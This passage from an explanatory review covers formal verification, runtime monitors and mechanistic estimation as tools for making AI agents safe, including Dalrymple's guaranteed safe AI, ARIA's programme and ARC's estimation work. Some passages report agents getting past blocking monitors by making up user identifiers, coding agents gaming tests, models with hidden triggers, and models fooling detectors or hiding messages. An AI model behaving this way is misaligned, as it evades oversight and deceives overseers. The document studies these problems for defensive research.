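where ¬ means "not" and **W** means "unless and until". This looks right but has two gaps. If the agent backs up the folder, edits it and then deletes it, the formula holds and the edits are lost. If the agent deletes the original and then the backup, the formula holds and everything is lost.

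A better rule is that an intact copy of the latest version must always exist. A monitor can enforce it by tracking which of three states the folder is in.

| State | Monitor confirms an identical copy | Agent edits the original | Agent asks to delete the original | Agent asks to delete the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | Move to "both" | No change | Block | Allow (any copy is out of date) |
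| Both | No change | Move to "original only" | Allow, move to "copy only" | Allow, move to "original only" |
| Copy only | No change | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | Block |

Restoring the original from the copy moves the folder from "copy only" back to "both".

The latest version exists at the start, when the folder is in the state "original only". Only deleting the last intact copy could change that, and the monitor blocks that deletion in both states where it could happen. The latest version therefore still exists after any number of commands. As with the barrier certificates for controllers, checking a single step is enough to prove this for a run of any length.

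Fifty folders can be in 3^50 combinations of states, but the rule applies to each folder separately, so the monitor needs only fifty small records.

The proof assumes that every command that changes a file passes through the monitor, that the comparison of the two copies is correct, that nothing else alters the files between the check and the deletion, and that the disk holding the copy does not fail. The rule is also narrow. It would allow the agent to copy all fifty folders to an obscure location and delete the originals, or to replace a report with a blank page, since the blank page is then the latest version.

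### What rule checkers have achieved

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for agents built on language models. Some methods check a whole plan before the agent starts, while others check each action just before it runs.

Checking an agent's whole plan can prevent harm before the agent has done anything irreversible. The tool AgentProof represents an agent's workflow as a graph of possible steps and checks the paths through it. This takes under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. It found that 55% of 18 workflows failed a policy about human approval. But this works only for agents with a fixed workflow, and most agents choose their next step after seeing the result of the last one. Other methods search every sequence of states that a plan could produce. They have handled plans of 5 to 30 actions,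 but a realistic programming job may need hundreds.

Checks on individual actions suit agents that make up their plans as they go. AgentSpec lets developers write rules that run when an agent attempts specified actions. It prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and added only milliseconds per rule. Agent-C applies rules while the model is writing, by ruling out text that would complete a forbidden tool call, so the model writes a permitted call instead. This raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%. Its task completion score also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%, probably because the agent got a usable alternative where other monitors would have just blocked it.

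Blocking unsafe actions does not always lead to a safe result. In one study of agents that handle customers' transactions, a monitor intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked one route, agents tried others, and some made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. Dantas and colleagues call this problem the verifier tax.

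A monitor that misses a few unsafe actions is weak protection against an agent that keeps trying. If the agent makes 20 unsafe attempts and the monitor independently catches each with probability 94%, it will catch all of them only 29% of the time. The file monitor blocks every forbidden deletion, so it does not have this weakness. But a blocked agent may fail to finish its job, or may do something harmful that the rule does not forbid.

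The evidence for all these methods is limited. Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims in the field and gave seven the lowest certainty rating, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

### Translating ordinary language into rules

Few people who know what an agent must not do can also write temporal logic, so researchers have used language models to translate rules into formulas. The leading models produce valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but a valid formula may not mean what the person who wrote the rule intended.

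Planetarium, a set of test problems, measures this gap for a formal language used to describe planning tasks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote valid descriptions 96.1% of the time but correct ones only 24.8%. The best specially trained model wrote correct ones 34.2% of the time. Current models probably do better, but Dantas and colleagues found no study that had brought the error rate below 10% across open-ended tasks.

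These errors are dangerous because later stages don't reveal them. If the rule is wrong, a verifier can correctly report that a plan does not break it even though the plan is unsafe. The first backup formula above would pass any grammar check. Some tools prompt the user to clarify an ambiguous requirement, and others split it into simpler parts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems generate cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. "Back up, edit, delete" is such a case for the two backup rules, and someone with no training in logic can see at once which verdict is right.

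### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want proofs to cover the consequences of an agent's actions as well as the actions themselves. They call their proposal guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
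- A **verifier** returns a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

The AI system can remain a black box, since the verifier can check each output instead of the network that produced it. The world model needs only enough detail to express the specification and predict the effects relevant to it.

They mainly argue that testing always assumes the test conditions resemble those in use, and that this assumption becomes harder to defend as AI systems grow more capable and change the conditions they operate in. They compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

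The proposal covers methods of very different strength, and the paper grades the options for each part. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, through causal models that experts have audited, to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier grades count as strong guarantees. They require either a sound bound on the probability of failure or a measure of how much the search has left uncovered. BEAVER's bounds on text seem to meet this standard, but only for specifications about the text itself.

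In the example of a self-driving car, the world model includes the car's other components, nearby vehicles, people and the weather. The specification is a ranked set of rules. While the car drives, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of rules that depends on weaker assumptions. The backup helps only if the monitors detect the problem in time.

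### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities that match or exceed those of people). No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation, so people can accept one from a system they do not trust.

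In this plan, powerful AI systems would discover useful algorithms and write them as ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets a specification. The final product would mostly exclude neural networks, because their workings are too messy to verify. Chips would run only code that comes with such a proof, and machines that make DNA would start only when given a proof of safety. People would still decide on the specifications, with help from AI.

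Tegmark and Omohundro say "only" because they expect hostile AI systems to find any weakness that a proof has not excluded. The Go programs show that a weakness can survive a long period of ordinary use and then make a program lose game after game. But this shows at most that proof is necessary, not that it is sufficient, because a proof makes something impossible only within its model. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

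### When the world model is wrong

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dalrymple in mid-2026 for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, said he had never understood how world models remove uncertainty. If he does not know whether to trust the agent, he said, having to trust a world model instead seems only to move the problem.

A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how much depends on the model. Suppose an agent provably meets its specification for *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The agent will then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

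(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, this is 99% for 100 steps but 37% for 10,000 steps. An engineer also has to estimate ε. By the rule for failure-free runs, showing with 95% confidence that ε is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent steps without an error.

Engineers can test a model of a road or a power grid without letting the agent do anything dangerous, and the results remain useful when a software update changes the agent. But an agent that searches for the best plan according to the model may choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong, so errors could be more common in use than in testing.

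One reply to such doubts is to use conservative models. When a person's actions cannot be predicted, Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing everything the person might do, without probabilities, and proving that the system is safe in every case. For example, a model might assume that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to three metres a second. A car that takes two seconds to stop would then have to treat everything within six metres of each pedestrian as occupied. The proof would be reliable, but the car would have to drive very slowly along any street with people on the pavement. This approach seems much less promising for an agent that talks to people, because people might do so many things after reading a message that hardly any message could be proved safe.

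Biology is also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that people can learn only by observation. One of their examples, an agent that diagnoses diseases, would need a more accurate model of the human body than anyone has.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general intelligence is feasible. He argues that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, and that a provable design might need an impractical amount of computing power. The physics argument is weaker, because existing theories are extremely accurate at the scale of machines and buildings. Missing facts about people and cells are much more likely to cause errors in a proof.

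Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This does not follow, because a plan needs to work along only one course of events, while a safety proof has to cover every course that could end in harm. The predictions might also exist only inside a network that nobody can audit. They reply more convincingly that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can check them.

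### Narrower problems and the ARIA programme

The most practical reply is to choose problems that need only a small world model. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI systems for biochemical design to release only designs that were provably safe for humans. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple preferred easier targets. He would verify that an automated factory makes only protective masks, rather than try to verify that a genetic sequence is not a virus.

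Dalrymple also described how people might use a powerful AI system they do not trust. They would keep it in a secure container and give it only problems with a single correct answer. For example, a request for a mask design would set the cost, weight and efficiency, followed by perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, such as a preference for the smoothest shape. The system would have to prove that its design was the single best one, which would leave it no room to hide a message or a flaw in the details. He guessed that such tasks produce 5 to 12% of economic output.

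Dalrymple set up his largest test of these ideas, a £59 million programme, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme originally aimed to show that AI could manage systems such as power grids and supply chains under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that it no longer made sense to pay a team to develop specialised ones. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme also cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its priority. Dalrymple became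 an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple said in the interview that the work on world models was on schedule but still almost entirely theoretical, with nothing people could try out.

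Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the specification and the world model can both be fairly small, and verified software has already done well there. In an earlier American programme, verified components withstood testers' sustained attempts to break into the systems built on them, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. But the funding round for physical applications was cancelled, so the current programme will produce less evidence about whether world models of physical systems can be accurate enough, the part of the proposal critics doubt most.

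### AI systems that write proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hardest. AI has made rapid progress on both.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested how well language models could write programs together with proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a small program can check. The models could search a library of existing mathematics and correct their work after each failed attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% of 423 specifications, with up to 50 calls to the model for each. Yao concludes that the field now needs harder tests based on modern code.

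Making proofs easier to produce could make verification practical for software that previously took too much work to verify. Proofs also make it harder for a coding agent to cheat by writing code that passes tests but works only on the tested inputs, because a proof has to cover every input the specification allows.

The specifications in Yao's experiment came with the problems, so the result is little evidence of whether models can write good ones. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. To exclude that program, someone has to add that the output must contain the same items as the input. Ammann expects that as more work is verified, trust will rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and her programme is funding tools that help people audit both. Even with better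 provers, checking that a world model matches the world will still require observation.

### What undecidability rules out

Some sceptics argue that proofs about complex programs are mathematically impossible. They can point to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

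A version of the argument applies to the file-managing agent. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a script will ever delete a file. Take any program *P* and write a script that runs *P* with deletion disabled and then deletes a file. The script deletes a file if and only if *P* finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

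This rules out a perfect checker for all scripts, but not proofs about particular ones. For example, there is a short proof that a script which only prints the date never deletes anything. A checker can also be sound but incomplete, like the range-tracking verifier in the first section, and run only the scripts it can prove safe. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal works this way, since whoever writes a program has to supply the proof and the hardware only has to check it.

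Developers can also make systems easier to reason about, for instance by using a programming language in which every loop has a fixed limit. A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations always finishes, so undecidability does not prevent proofs about a single output. These proofs are difficult because of the amount of computation they require, as with the controllers.

The problem returns when an agent can write and run its own scripts, because nobody can restrict in advance what the scripts will contain. The file monitor still works if it runs in the operating system and checks each deletion as a script attempts it, because it then doesn't have to predict what the script will do.

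## Turning an understanding of a network into a bound or an estimate

The verifiers in the previous sections work without information about how a network does its task, but the computation they require grows quickly with the size of the network and the range of inputs. If researchers know the method a trained network has learned, they may be able to check that method instead, in far fewer steps. They have used such knowledge to shorten proofs and, more recently, to replace proofs with estimates computed from the weights. So far this has worked only for tiny or untrained networks.

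### Proofs that use an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that a network is right on at least a share *b* of all inputs. Such a proof also shows that the failure rate is at most 1 − *b*.

Each proof combines a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number *b* with a mathematical argument that *b* is never above the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the program on a particular network then proves that its accuracy is at least *b*. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, since anyone checking the proof has to repeat them.

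In a compact proof, a program computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy. It uses an explanation of the network to skip most of the inputs, and wherever the explanation leaves something out, it assumes the values that would lower the accuracy most. This approach lies between a program that always returns 0, which is very short and never wrong but useless, and exhaustive testing, which gives the exact accuracy but requires running the network on every possible input.

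### The largest of four numbers

The test network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It is a one-layer transformer with about 8,300 parameters and one attention head, which determines how much each position in the input contributes to the output. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting weights. On average, the copies were right on 99.92% of inputs.

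All the copies had learned much the same method. The head gives each number a weight that grows exponentially with the number's size, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 12, 40, 7, 31, the head gives 40 nearly 70,000 times as much weight as 31, so the output is 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The last number also affects the output without passing through the head, but only slightly.

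The brute-force proof ignores all this and runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million.

A much shorter proof relies on the head adding up separate contributions. In the example, the 12 and the 7 both pull the output away from 40. If the network still outputs 40 when the input contains two 12s and when it contains two 7s, it must also output 40 when there is one of each, because a 12 and a 7 together cannot pull harder than the stronger of those two pairs. The program therefore needs to check only combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than 64³ (about 262,000) of these, and the program assumes the worst order for each.

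Even shorter proofs involve only two numbers at a time. They rely on the head giving almost no weight to numbers well below the largest. The program groups all such numbers together and assumes that the input contains the most harmful of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
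| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Two numbers at a time, with a cruder treatment of attention | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% |

The three-number proof takes about 4 million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The gap comes from inputs on which the program could not confirm that the network was right, not from mistakes it found.

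Small changes to the method can have a large effect on the bound. Suppose a program needs the minimum of *f*(*y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*), where *f* is 0 or 10 depending on *y*, and *g* is close to 10 when *f* is 0 and close to 0 when *f* is 10. The sum is always about 10. A program that minimizes *f* and *g* separately will use a different *y* for each and report a bound of about 0. If it first moves the average of *g* over *z* into *f*, it will get nearly 10. The researchers could tell where to apply this trick because their explanation showed which quantities barely depended on one of their variables. Without it, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%.

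A more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound. One part of the explanation is that the weight a number receives depends on its size and not on the last number in the input. This is nearly true of every copy of the network, and proofs that rely on it gave tighter bounds for the copies that fit it better. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof that covers copying, which they attribute partly to not fully understanding how the network copies.

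A bound can therefore serve as a score for an explanation. Interpretability researchers need such a score. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a case where two teams studied networks trained on the same algebraic task and produced explanations that looked valid but contradicted each other. They compared four approaches to explaining networks and judged compact proofs promising because they reward several of the qualities that make a scientific explanation good. Their assessment is not fully independent, since Jaburi had contributed to one of the proofs by Gross and colleagues, and the paper adds no new proof.

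### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle, working out how approximation errors combine, appeared even in this one-layer network. The head computes its weights by multiplying several matrices. The product is very close to a simple pattern, so replacing it with that pattern causes little error. To save more computation, the researchers tried approximating each matrix before multiplying. Each approximation was good, but they did not know how the errors would combine and had to assume the worst case. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proven accuracy too low to be useful.

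This gap can be large. If 10,000 errors are each either +0.001 or −0.001, and their signs are independent, their total will typically have a magnitude of about 0.1. If all the signs agree, the magnitude will be 10. A proof has to allow for 10 unless it can show that the signs do not all agree.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network cancel. They may cancel only because nothing pushes them in the same direction. If so, better interpretability will not remove the problem, which should get worse in networks with many layers, because each layer adds errors and passes on the earlier ones. The test network also lacked the layers of ordinary neurons found in language models. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Christiano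 that funded their project, has taken this approach.

### Estimates without proof or sampling

A mechanistic estimate of a network's behaviour is deduced from the network's weights instead of inferred from sampled outputs. It treats unexplained things as unrelated to each other, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst case. For the 10,000 errors above, it would give a typical total of 0.1. The estimate can be wrong, but it can still be useful when nobody can rule out a coincidence.

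When such an estimate is wrong, ARC expects to find a reason. For example, a circuit might read three random bits and output 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of both bits being 1, so an estimator that treats the pairs as independent gives the circuit a 1/16 chance of outputting 1. The true probability is 1/8, because the pairs share *x*₂. An explanation that includes the shared bit corrects the estimate without anyone running the circuit.

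ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2³⁰ possible inputs. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2³⁰, or about one in ten million, because it would keep the estimate of 0 for every input it hasn't tested. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation, and the estimator may put the average at 1 once it has that explanation.

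This rule makes sense for a model with a hidden trigger, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example of such a model, which behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

### Training against an estimated failure rate

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how the estimates would be used in adversarial training. Developers would build a failure detector, for example a group of language models that examine each output at length. An adversary would search for a distribution of inputs, rather than single inputs, on which the detector often flags the model's outputs. Both this search and the training require the probability of a flag. Sampling is too slow for this when failures are rare, so ARC wants to compute the probability from the structure of the model, the detector and the distribution. Developers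 could then train away a failure that never occurred during training.

For example, suppose an analysis of the detector shows that it flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and an analysis of the model shows that the three are independent. If each holds once in a million outputs, the failure rate is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring this rate directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about a million samples each, or 3 million in total. The estimate would be rough, because a million samples will contain, on average, only one example of the condition being measured.

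The result depends almost entirely on the claim that the three conditions are independent. If the same unusual situation causes all three, the true rate could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate, and the 3 million samples would probably not reveal this. Importance sampling can also miss a way of failing, but its estimates are unlikely to be far too high, and no comparable rule covers a mechanistic estimate for a particular trained network.

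The plan also depends on the detector, and a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it. ARC hopes to catch this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that the detector approves for an unusual reason. One ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, conceded that nobody had turned this hope into a precise conjecture and that work on it was mostly on hold.

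### The matching sampling principle

ARC compares the accuracy of its estimates with that of random sampling. It conjectures that every network design has a mechanistic estimator that, given a short explanation of the particular network, is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

In symbols, a network with weights θ computes an output *M*(*c*, *x*) from a context *c* and a random input *x*. For a given context, let μ(*c*) be the average output over all *x* and σ²(*c*) the variance. The estimator *G* receives the weights, the context, a tolerance ε and an explanation π, whose length may be at most a fixed multiple of the number of weights. The principle states that for every θ there is a π such that

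average over *c* of [*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − μ(*c*)]² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of σ²(*c*),

and that *G* takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network.

The right-hand side is the error of ordinary sampling. The average of *N* independent runs has a variance of σ²/*N*, which is ε²σ² when *N* is 1/ε². With ε = 0.01, the estimator is allowed about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network take, and it has to be at least as accurate as their average.

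If the estimator were used for only one question about the network, the explanation could just contain the answer. With a random context, there are far too many possible questions for it to contain every answer, so the explanation has to describe how the network works.

ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling, because some facts about a network have no explanation. Suppose a network ignores all but ten of its 100 input bits and happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The estimator can use an explanation to find the ten bits that matter, but it then has to try the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling. Trained networks should contain much more structure than this, so ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones.

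The principle is a conjecture, and it is not quite a mathematical statement because the word "mechanistic" is undefined. It would also be of little use if nobody could find the explanation. ARC therefore has a stronger version, in which a second algorithm runs alongside the network's training and builds the explanation in about the time that training takes. Even if this doubled the cost of training, ARC would consider it well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

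### A network with ten parameters

To see how far understanding can go, ARC has tried to explain some very small trained networks completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. In the family ARC has studied longest, each network reads a list of numbers drawn at random from a standard bell curve and should output the position of the second-largest. The smallest network in this family reads two numbers, *x*₀ and then *x*₁, so it should output the position of the smaller one.

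This network has two neurons, A and B. If *x*₀ is positive, their values after the network has read both numbers are

A = ReLU(*x*₁ − *ax*₀) and B = ReLU(*bx*₀ − *x*₁),

where training has made *a* a number between 0 and 1 and *b* a number of at least 1. The network then computes

Δ = *q*B − *p*A,

where *p* and *q* are positive. It answers that *x*₁ is smaller if Δ is positive, and that *x*₀ is smaller if Δ is negative. Each ReLU is either on or off, which leaves three cases.

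| Value of *x*₁ | Neurons on | Δ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below *ax*₀ | B | *q*(*bx*₀ − *x*₁), always positive | *x*₁ is smaller, which is right |
| Between *ax*₀ and *bx*₀ | A and B | (*pa* + *qb*)*x*₀ − (*p* + *q*)*x*₁ | Depends on the sign |
| Above *bx*₀ | A | −*p*(*x*₁ − *ax*₀), always negative | *x*₀ is smaller, which is right |

The network can therefore give a wrong answer only in the middle case. In that case its answer switches at *x*₁ = *rx*₀, where *r* = (*pa* + *qb*)/(*p* + *q*), while the right answer switches at *x*₁ = *x*₀. If *r* were exactly 1, the network would never be wrong. After training, *r* is within about one part in 2,048 of 1. The three other cases, for negative *x*₀, work the same way.

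The rest is geometry. Plot each input as a point with coordinates *x*₀ and *x*₁. Because both numbers come from the same bell curve, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The network is wrong only in the thin wedges between the line where its answer changes and the diagonal. Two lines with slopes 1 and 1 + 1/2,048 are about 1/4,096 of a radian apart, and there is one wedge on each side of the centre. Out of a full circle of 2π, the wedges take up

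2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a handful of operations. A random sample of 13,000 inputs would contain only one error on average, and measuring the rate to within about 10% would take over a million inputs.

ARC also uses a method it calls surprise accounting to check whether this is a full understanding. An explanation should not rest on more coincidences than training could have produced. ARC had to check the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them (14 yes-or-no facts, or 14 bits), compare two coefficients in each of the four outer cases (4 bits), and confirm two matches to one part in 2,048 (11 bits each). The total is 40 bits, which is plausibly about as much as training had to get right, so ARC is fairly confident that nothing is left to explain.

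### Networks with 32 and 432 parameters

The next network reads a list of three numbers, has four neurons and 32 parameters, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking its linear regions one by one would no longer count as an explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC used approximate symmetries to handle many regions together and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It believes it more or less understands this network, and used what it learned to build by hand a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

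ARC has not managed this with a 16-neuron network that picks out the second-largest of ten numbers. The network has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One stores the largest of the numbers before the latest one, or zero if that is larger, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds that value. Some of the five compute the maximum of the list with one number left out. When the number left out is the largest, this maximum is the second-largest number in the list. ARC also built a 22-neuron network by hand from ten such maxima, and it is right 99% of the time.

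Most of the other 11 neurons have many connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of its hand-built version. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons become more complicated, much as they did in the compact proofs. ARC therefore has a partial explanation but cannot turn it into an estimate of the network's accuracy that can compete with sampling. It published the problem as an open challenge and said that success on most of its larger networks would be a major research breakthrough.

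The challenge was probably still open several months later, when ARC wrote that good estimates for trained networks were difficult "even for tiny models". A language model can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so fully understanding the model would include understanding how it does this.

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. Given a particular MLP with random weights, the method estimates its average output over random inputs without running it.

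One way to estimate a network's average output is to pass statistics about the inputs through the network instead of the inputs themselves. Suppose a neuron computes *z* = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent draws from a standard bell curve. Then *z* also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU(*z*) is therefore exactly 5/√(2π), or about 2.0, and we can calculate it without sampling any inputs.

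The next layer is harder because its inputs have passed through a ReLU and no longer follow bell curves. But each neuron in a wide network adds up hundreds of them, and a sum of many nearly independent quantities is close to a bell curve. To account for the small differences from a bell curve, the method uses statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones would all be zero if the values followed bell curves exactly. Wu and colleagues choose a highest order *K* and compute the cumulants up to that order for each layer from those of the layer before. In a network with *n* neurons per layer, the mean squared error is then of order 1/*n*^*K*.

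Sampling takes of order *n*²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε², because each run multiplies by matrices with *n*² entries and it needs 1/ε² runs. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes of order *n*/ε², which is less by a factor of *n*. The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the width *n* grows.
- The weights are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 2/*n*, and the inputs also follow a standard bell curve.
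- The function that each neuron applies is a polynomial, which ReLU is not, although the researchers expect to be able to remove this condition.
- The target ε² is at most of order 1/*n*², but shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*.

The error is also an average over random choices of weights, so a particular network could do worse.

The experiments used ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. To find the true averages, the researchers ran each network on 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion. At a width of 256, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The theorem implies that a wider network would restore the advantage, but it does not specify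 the width needed.

These gains are measured in arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously tried to optimise the code.

### Rare events in random networks

The results on rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the networks with four hidden layers so that each output was 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3, which can be very small for some random weights. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer, at about one in 570,000. It did better than all the alternatives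 they tested until events became as rare as about one in 50 million.

This kind of rare event is favourable for estimation because a value in a random network becomes large when many small contributions happen to have the same sign, and cumulants describe such sums well. But a trained model that deletes files when it sees a certain folder name would fail because of a specific mechanism, which a few low-order statistics could easily miss.

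Wu and colleagues also showed that the estimates can guide training, as ARC's plan requires. They trained a small network to imitate a random one by reducing the estimated difference between the two, without running either on sample inputs. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### The estimation contest

ARC invited others to improve on its method in a public contest run with the competition platform AIcrowd. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the network's average outputs using no more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best methods not to use sampling.

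AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced the first scored round in June 2026, with $50,000 in prizes. The networks had 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers, much deeper than those on which ARC's method had beaten sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's survey of the published methods, concluded that methods based on cumulants could not compete. The survey warns that its sample is biased, because prizes for the best score give entrants a reason to keep good methods secret. One entrant counted 864 submissions with better scores than his own, almost none of which came with a description.

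This result shows that ARC's advantage over sampling depends on the shape of the network. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method depends on the number of layers divided by the width. That ratio was 1/64 for the networks with four hidden layers, on which the method easily beat sampling, and 1/8 in Phase 1. The result does not refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that a good estimator exists, whether or not people can find it quickly.

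For Phase 2, the organisers chose networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, explicitly to make cumulant methods more competitive. The ratio of depth to width is back to 1/64, but AIcrowd still expects the depth to be a challenge. Phase 2 offers another $100,000 in prizes and accepts entries until 17 October 2026.

### From random to trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts training with random weights, so the result for random networks is part of the base case. The missing inductive step is a method for updating the estimate each time training changes the weights.

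The existing method relies on the weights being random. In a random network, the most important departures from a bell curve are the low-order ones, which the method tracks. Training can make particular high-order departures important, and there are far too many high-order departures to track them all. ARC hopes to identify the ones that matter by using an explanation built during training. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from some more structured distribution, which would turn the problem back into one about random networks.

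In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on a limited case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. The explanation given to ARC's method includes a summary of what the network computes, and the method then has to sum an infinite series. ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, but was still looking for an efficient way to do it when the difference in width was less extreme.

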